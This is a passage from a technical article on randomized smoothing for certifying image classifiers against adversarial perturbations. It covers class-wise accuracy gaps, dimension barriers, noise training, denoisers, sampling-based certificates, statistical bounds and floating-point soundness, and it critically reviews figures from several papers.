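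Real networks can do this because their decision regions need not be bounded. Mohapatra and colleagues consider unbounded regions shaped like cones, whose tips retreat in proportion to σ. They prove that for CIFAR-10 with ten classes, the tip retreats if the angle between the cone's axis and its side is below 83.2°. With two classes, it retreats for any cone narrower than a half-space. For two classes at σ = 0.25, the calculated retreat is about 13.9 at 45°, 2.4 at 80° and 0.24 at 89°.

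However, a high input dimension does not by itself increase what smoothing removes. At σ = 0.25, a point at distance 1 from a flat boundary has a smoothed score of 0.99997, whether it has three coordinates or three thousand. A region that is a ball in ten coordinates and unrestricted in the others needs a radius of only about 0.76 for its centre to have a smoothed score of 1/2. The effect of smoothing therefore depends on how many directions the boundary curves in, and the theorems about balls and cones describe unfavourable shapes rather than all classifiers.

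### Unequal accuracy between classes

If some classes have more compact regions than others, smoothing should reduce their accuracy more. Mohapatra and colleagues tested this on networks that had never trained on noisy images. Without smoothing, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy ranged from 78 percent on its worst class to 96 percent on its best. After smoothing at σ = 0.25, at least eight of the ten classes had 0 percent accuracy, and the best had 72 percent. At σ = 0.5 the best class reached 98 percent, which suggests that the network gave almost every noisy image the same label. On ImageNet, the median class's accuracy fell from 78 percent to 10 percent at σ = 0.25, and to 0 at σ = 0.5.

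Training on noisy images helps considerably, but the gap between the worst and best classes still grows from about 26 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.0. With noise training on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Average certified radius | Average for correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
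| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |

The fourth column, which counts a wrong prediction as a radius of 0, peaks at about σ = 0.5 because stronger noise makes more predictions wrong, even though correct predictions keep getting larger radii. Similarly, the certified radius at the centre of a ball first grows with σ and then drops to zero as the region vanishes.

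The experiments don't measure the shapes of the networks' regions, so they can't show that compactness causes the gap. Cats, the worst class in the paper's examples, may simply be harder to recognize through noise. The gap matters whatever its cause, because overall certified accuracy can hide a class that the smoothed classifier almost never recognizes.

### Perturbations bounded per pixel

Smoothing has another drawback when an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. Such a change can have a Euclidean length of ε√d, so a certified radius R covers per-pixel changes only up to R/√d. A radius of 1 covers changes of about 4.6 brightness levels out of 255 for CIFAR-10, but only 0.66 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Covering 8 levels in the larger image would take a radius of 12.2. In practice, sampling can certify a radius of at most about 4σ, so σ would have to be at least 3, or three times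 the full brightness range of a pixel.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove that changing the noise distribution cannot remove the dependence on √d under two conditions:

- Robustness: if a class has a smoothed score of at least ½ + s at one input, it keeps at least ½ at every input within distance ε.
- Accuracy: for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has smoothed scores that differ by at least ℓ between them.

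Distance here means the largest change to any one pixel. If s/ℓ is below a certain constant, ε can be at most a constant times (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/√d. The theorem covers every noise distribution, even one that differs from input to input. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on d, so another distribution could improve on it by at most a constant factor.

The barrier assumes that the certificate uses only the class's score under the noise. The robustness condition therefore has to hold for every base classifier with that score, including the half-space that is most vulnerable to a per-pixel attack. A certificate that uses more information about the base classifier can avoid the barrier. Yang and colleagues mention a method that computes many statistics of the base classifier's output, which takes about 100 times as much computation. Double sampling gets the extra information from a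 second noise distribution. Yang and colleagues also leave open whether a better treatment of several classes could help.

The accuracy condition is stricter than Yang and colleagues suggest. They call it very mild because the base classifier that separates the two inputs can be completely arbitrary, but the condition applies even to two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other. At σ = 0.5, the best base classifier separates their smoothed scores by 0.68, but at σ = 5 by only 0.08. The condition therefore rules out strong noise, although an image classifier rarely needs to distinguish two such images.

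If we enlarge an image by copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block, the base classifier can average each block first. Averaging four pixels halves the noise, so the enlarged image can have twice the noise level and get the same scores as the original. The certified Euclidean radius and √d both double, so the certified per-pixel change stays the same. Real high-resolution images contain new detail as well as repeated information, so they lie between this example and the theorem's worst case.

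For Euclidean perturbations, the theorem shows only that the radius cannot grow with d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that this radius shrinks like 1/√d. The upper limit it cites is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball's radius is close to σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ in any high dimension. The paper's plot shows a decline because it sets σ = 1/√d.

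One method splits an image into two interleaved half-images, smooths a classifier on each, and adds the scores. If there are two classes and the winning class scores p on both halves, the certified radius is √2·σΦ⁻¹(p), compared with σΦ⁻¹(p) for ordinary smoothing. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.91 instead of 0.64.

The gain depends on the half-images scoring as well as the whole image. For a half-space that relies equally on both halves, each half-image is only 1/√2 as far from the boundary in its own space as the whole image is from its own, which exactly cancels the gain. Neighbouring pixels in photographs share much of their information, so in practice the scores may fall by less.

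### Fitting the base classifier to the noise

The shrinkage results take the base classifier as fixed, but its designer can choose one whose regions survive the averaging. The simplest way is to train on noisy copies of each image, so that the network learns to return the right class throughout the surrounding cloud of noise. For the usual logarithmic loss, the average loss over noisy copies is never smaller than the loss of the smoothed score. Noise training therefore reduces an upper limit on the loss that matters. (Mohapatra and colleagues call it a lower limit, which reverses the inequality.)

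A small upper limit guarantees a small loss, but the classifier that minimizes the limit may not be the best one to smooth. Suppose half the training data belong to class 1 and lie at 0. The other half belong to class 2, with 45 percent of the data at −0.2 and 5 percent far away at 10. At σ = 0.5, the noisy copies from 0 and −0.2 mostly overlap, and class 1 is slightly more common among them. The classifier with the fewest errors on noisy copies puts its boundary at about −0.23, so it assigns both 0 and −0.2 to class 1.

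Smoothing keeps both points in class 1, which leaves class 2 with an accuracy of 10 percent. A boundary halfway between the points would make more errors on noisy copies, but after smoothing it would label both points correctly, with a certified radius of 0.1. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that data like this can produce large gaps in accuracy between classes.

They also trained on more noisy copies of each image. With 10 copies instead of 1, accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class at σ = 0.25 rose from 55 to 68 percent, but with 50 copies it fell to 48 percent. They see this as a sign of a fundamental problem with noise training. However, more copies only give a more precise estimate of the same average loss, so the drop at 50 may come from the training procedure.

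Salman and colleagues train the smoothed classifier adversarially, which targets the certified radius more directly. Their method trains the network on inputs where its average over noisy copies is weakest, not just where one noisy copy fails. Each search for such an input uses between one and eight noise vectors, and the training step that follows reuses them. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

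The improvement was largest where smoothing had performed poorly. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 19 to 28 percent at radius 2 and from 49 to 56 percent at radius 0.5. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 43 to 58 percent, and to 63 percent with pretraining and extra unlabelled images. The certificate was unchanged, so the gains came entirely from a better base classifier.

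One can also put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from an image, in front of the classifier without changing the classifier itself. Like a filter applied after the noise, the denoiser counts as part of the base classifier, so the certificate still holds. It also enlarges the decision regions. If it could always recover the original image, every noisy copy would receive the label the classifier gives that image, however small the classifier's own region around it was.

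Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, trained denoisers to make a fixed classifier give a noisy image the label it gave the clean one. When they had access to the classifier's internals, they trained through the classifier itself, and otherwise through substitute networks. They obtained these certified accuracies on ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
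|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4% | 0% |
| With denoiser, no access to internals | 31% | 12% |
| With denoiser, access to internals | 33% | 14% |
| Network trained on noisy images | 52% | 39% |

Denoising recovers much of what the ordinary network loses, but these denoisers did not match noise training. They came closer on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, with 56 percent against 59 for noise training. The version without access needs only the classifier's answers, so it could also be applied to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

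Better denoisers and classifiers then reversed the order. Carlini and colleagues (2023) combined a diffusion model as the denoiser with a large pretrained classifier and certified 71 percent of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, without training either network for the task. Part of this gain comes from the classifier, which is much more accurate than a ResNet-50 even on clean images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* still used the same combination in 2025.

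## The exact transform and its estimate from samples

A neural network's smoothed score has no closed formula, so computing it would require numerical integration over the whole input space. Doing this on a grid is infeasible, since even two grid points per coordinate would take about 10^925 runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image.

Random sampling works because its error doesn't depend on the dimension. If a class has a smoothed score of p, the fraction of n independent noisy copies assigned to that class has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), whether the input has three coordinates or 150,528.

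### From votes to a certificate

Cohen and colleagues certify a prediction in four steps:

1. Run 100 noisy copies through the base classifier and take the most common class as the candidate A.
2. Run 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on pA that holds with confidence 1 − α, where α = 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds ½, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

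The lower bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the score at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability α. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is 0.897, so the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.632, compared with 0.641 if pA were known to be 0.9. With 90 votes out of 100, the bound falls to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38.

The second batch has to consist of new samples. If two classes are evenly matched, either could get a high count by chance, so choosing the top class from the same counts used to certify it would double the chance of a false certificate. A wrong guess from the first batch does little harm, because that class will rarely get enough votes in the second, so the procedure will usually abstain.

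The procedure sets the runner-up's score to its largest possible value, pB = 1 − pA, instead of estimating it. This makes the radius too small when many classes share the remaining votes. If pA is 0.45 and no other class scores above 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5, but the procedure will almost always abstain, however many samples it uses.

### Predictions without a radius

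Returning a label without a radius takes far fewer samples. Cohen and colleagues compare the two most common classes and return the leader only if so large a lead would be rare when both classes are equally likely. If just two classes receive votes and α = 0.001, the leader needs 67 votes out of 100, or about 51.7 percent of 10,000. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, this test returned no label for 12 percent of images with 100 samples per image, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. A prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds.

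An attacker can exploit the abstentions with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, where the winning score may be barely above one half. The exact smoothed classifier still returns the right class, but a sampled prediction will usually abstain.

Certifying a lead instead of a bare majority fixes this. The Lipschitz property of the exact transform keeps a score of pA above m within a distance of σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(m)). For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and m = 0.6, this distance is 0.51, compared with 0.64 for a bare majority. With two classes and a score of 0.6, a prediction from 1,000 copies returns the right label about 99.9 percent of the time.

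### The sampled average is a step function

Suppose we draw n noise vectors z₁, …, z_n once and use the same ones for every input. The estimated score is then

p̂(x) = (1/n)(f(x + z₁) + … + f(x + z_n)),

an average of n shifted copies of the base score. For a hard classifier this is a step function. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps, usually by 1/n, wherever x crosses the boundary of one of the copies. It therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and its gradient is zero wherever it exists.

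The sampled average is a poor low-pass filter. At σ = 0.5, the exact transform almost completely removes a wave of period 0.5, but an average over n = 100,000 noise vectors typically leaves about 1/√n, or 0.3 percent, of its amplitude. It leaves about the same fraction of any wave with a shorter period.

In the worst case, the small jumps all happen together. Suppose a base classifier returns A only in tiny balls around the n points x + z₁, …, x + z_n. Its estimated score for A is 1 at x and 0 a tiny distance away, while the exact smoothed score is close to 0 at both. Building this classifier would require knowing the noise vectors in advance. If the classifier is fixed before the noise is drawn, this coincidence is extremely unlikely, and the confidence bound accounts for it.

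The classifier must not change during sampling. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give the example of a program that returns 0 on its first million runs and 1 afterwards. Such a program could easily obtain false certificates.

A certificate starts with a statistical lower bound, obtained by sampling, on the exact smoothed score at x. The smoothness of the exact transform extends that bound to a ball around x. The guarantee applies to the exact smoothed classifier, which sampling can only estimate. Fixing the random seed makes a program's predictions repeatable, but the program then computes a step function, to which the certificate doesn't apply.

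Refuting a certificate takes enough samples at x + δ to show, with high confidence, that the exact classifier returns a different label there. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce a 2022 attack that reportedly found adversarial examples inside certified radii. They point out that the attack seems to have tried many perturbations and accepted a single wrong majority vote as proof. Near a boundary, such a search will eventually find a majority vote that is wrong by chance.

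### Convergence at every input

If the base function has a Lipschitz constant L, the sampled average approaches the exact transform at every input as the number of samples grows, as in the one-variable lemma of Zheng and colleagues. However, their proof incorrectly bounds the largest error by L times the difference between the average of |z_i| and its expected value, σ√(2/π). For f(x) = x and a single noise value of exactly σ√(2/π), this bound is 0 but the error is 0.80σ.

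The conclusion is still true. The error is at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the sampled noise and the Gaussian. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other, and it tends to zero as n grows.

In high dimensions, adding samples lowers the error limit far too slowly to make it useful. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a new noise vector typically lies about 37 away from the nearest of 100,000 sampled ones, so the error limit is at least 37L. A certificate avoids this problem because it needs an accurate estimate at only one input.

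### The sampling ceiling

Suppose all n votes go to the candidate. A class with smoothed score p achieves this with probability pⁿ, so the data rule out only scores with pⁿ below α. The lower bound is α^(1/n), and no certificate can exceed

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the ceiling is 3.81σ. The last column below assumes the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, 110 seconds per 100,000 copies:

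| Noisy copies | Lower bound on pA | Ceiling | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ | 18 minutes |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 4.83σ | 3 hours |

At the lower end of the table, taking ten times as many samples adds only about half a σ to the radius. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes (Cohen and colleagues give a rough figure of 100,000), 5σ requires 24 million, and 6σ requires 7 billion, which would take about three months per image.

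The ceiling applies even to a classifier that returns the same class everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. It also causes the sudden drops in published accuracy curves. In a CIFAR-10 test by Voráček and Hein at σ = 0.25, ordinary smoothing had a certified accuracy of 46.8 percent at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1. The ceiling at that noise level is 0.95, so certified accuracy at radius 1 would be zero however stable the predictions were.

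Raising the confidence takes many fewer extra samples than raising the radius. The 0.1 percent risk applies to each image separately, so a test set of 10,000 images could have up to 10 expected false certificates. Dividing α by 500 gives 99.9 percent confidence that all 500 certificates in an ImageNet test are correct, and it lowers the ceiling on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

### Getting more from the same samples

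The ordinary confidence bound requires choosing n in advance. If one checked the votes repeatedly and stopped once they looked good enough, the chance of error would exceed α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. To test only whether a prediction is stable at a given radius, one can then stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear.

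Voráček also proposes a randomized version of the Clopper–Pearson bound that gives strictly stronger certificates. Because vote counts are whole numbers, the ordinary bound's chance of error is usually below α. The textbook form of the randomized bound brings it up to α by multiplying the probability of the observed count by a random weight between 0 and 1. The gain at the ceiling is small. With a weight of ½, 100,000 unanimous votes certify 3.84σ instead of 3.81σ.

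Liang tries to improve the estimate of the gap between the winner and its rivals. The usual method bounds each class's score separately, divides α among the bounds, and subtracts the worst cases. For soft scores, Liang instead takes the winner's score minus the highest rival's on each noisy copy and bounds the average of these differences. The result is safe because the average of the highest rival score is never below the highest average score. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the share of images classified correctly with a certified gap of at least 0.5 changed as follows:

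| Noisy copies | Separate bounds | Direct bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.7% | 17.3% |
| 300 | 29.6% | 30.1% |
| 500 | 32.2% | 32.9% |

(The paper labels these thresholds as radii, but they appear to be gaps between scores.) The relative gain shrinks from about 11 percent to 2 percent, so it would probably be negligible at the usual 100,000 copies.

Liang reports larger gains for the gap after applying Φ⁻¹, up to 34 percent with 100 copies and 7 percent with 500. As described, however, this method averages Φ⁻¹ of the individual scores, whereas the certificate requires Φ⁻¹ of the average score. Suppose there are two classes and the winner scores 0.5 on half the noisy copies and 0.9 on the rest. Its smoothed score is 0.7, which gives a radius of 0.26 at σ = 0.5. Applying Φ⁻¹ to each score before averaging would give 0.32, which the theorem doesn't support. Liang replaces Φ⁻¹ with a polynomial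 approximation, but applying a close approximation before averaging causes the same problem.

The hard-vote results also need caution. At each of the four highest thresholds, from a transformed gap of 3.0 to 4.5, certified accuracy rises from zero to 53.8 percent, which Liang lists as an infinite gain. Liang doesn't state the sample size for these figures, but the zeros are consistent with 100 copies, because 100 unanimous votes can certify a transformed gap of at most 3.0 at α = 0.001. A two-class classifier with a true gap of 4.5 has pA ≈ 0.988 and would still produce 100 unanimous votes only 29 percent of the time.

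The printed formula probably explains the anomaly. It uses the probability of a result strictly better than the observed one, but a valid bound must also include the probability of the observed result. No result is better than a unanimous vote, so when the vote is unanimous, the formula places no limit on the gap.

### Rounding errors and a sound implementation

Rounding can invalidate smoothing certificates as well as deterministic ones, and Voráček and Hein show that this can happen even though each rounding error is tiny. The theorem relies on the noise distributions around x and x + δ covering the same points with different probabilities. After rounding, the values that a noisy pixel can take depend on the original pixel, and over thousands of pixels the two distributions may have almost no points in common. The smoothed score at x then gives almost no information about the score at x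 + δ.

For one specially constructed base classifier, the usual procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around an input, although the prediction was different at a distance of about 0.8. Tests showed no substantial effect of rounding on ordinary image classifiers. But the theorem is supposed to hold for any base classifier, and a company could exploit the loophole to obtain false certificates on a known test set. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants does not give a useful bound on the effect of rounding on the network's output, because the product is between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰ for the deep networks in use.

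Their solution defines a base classifier that rounds each noisy pixel to the nearest of a fixed set of brightness levels, 1/255 apart, before running the network. Like clipping, this rounding is part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. A rounded pixel has only finitely many possible values, and the probability of each is an area under the bell curve. The program calculates these areas to very high precision, then uses random 64-bit integers to draw the rounded pixel values directly instead of adding rounded noise to the image.

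The only remaining assumption is access to fair coin tosses. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the probability of drawing even one pixel value wrongly is less than 4 in a million. In the constructed example, the certified radius falls from 1.26 to a valid 0.6.

The extra time is negligible if the program reuses the same noise for every test image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies then took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, but it took 31.7 seconds when the program drew new noise for each image. Each certificate keeps its 0.1 percent risk of error, but errors on different images are no longer independent. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, certified accuracy never differed from that of the usual procedure by more than 0.4 percentage points, or two of the 500 test images.

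The method is fast because digital images already use a fixed set of brightness levels. For inputs that can take any value, one can round the input, certify the rounded version, and subtract the distance between the original and rounded inputs from the radius. With 3,072 coordinates and levels 0.001 apart, this reduces the radius by at most 0.028. The paper reports 0.055, which is twice the value its formula gives.
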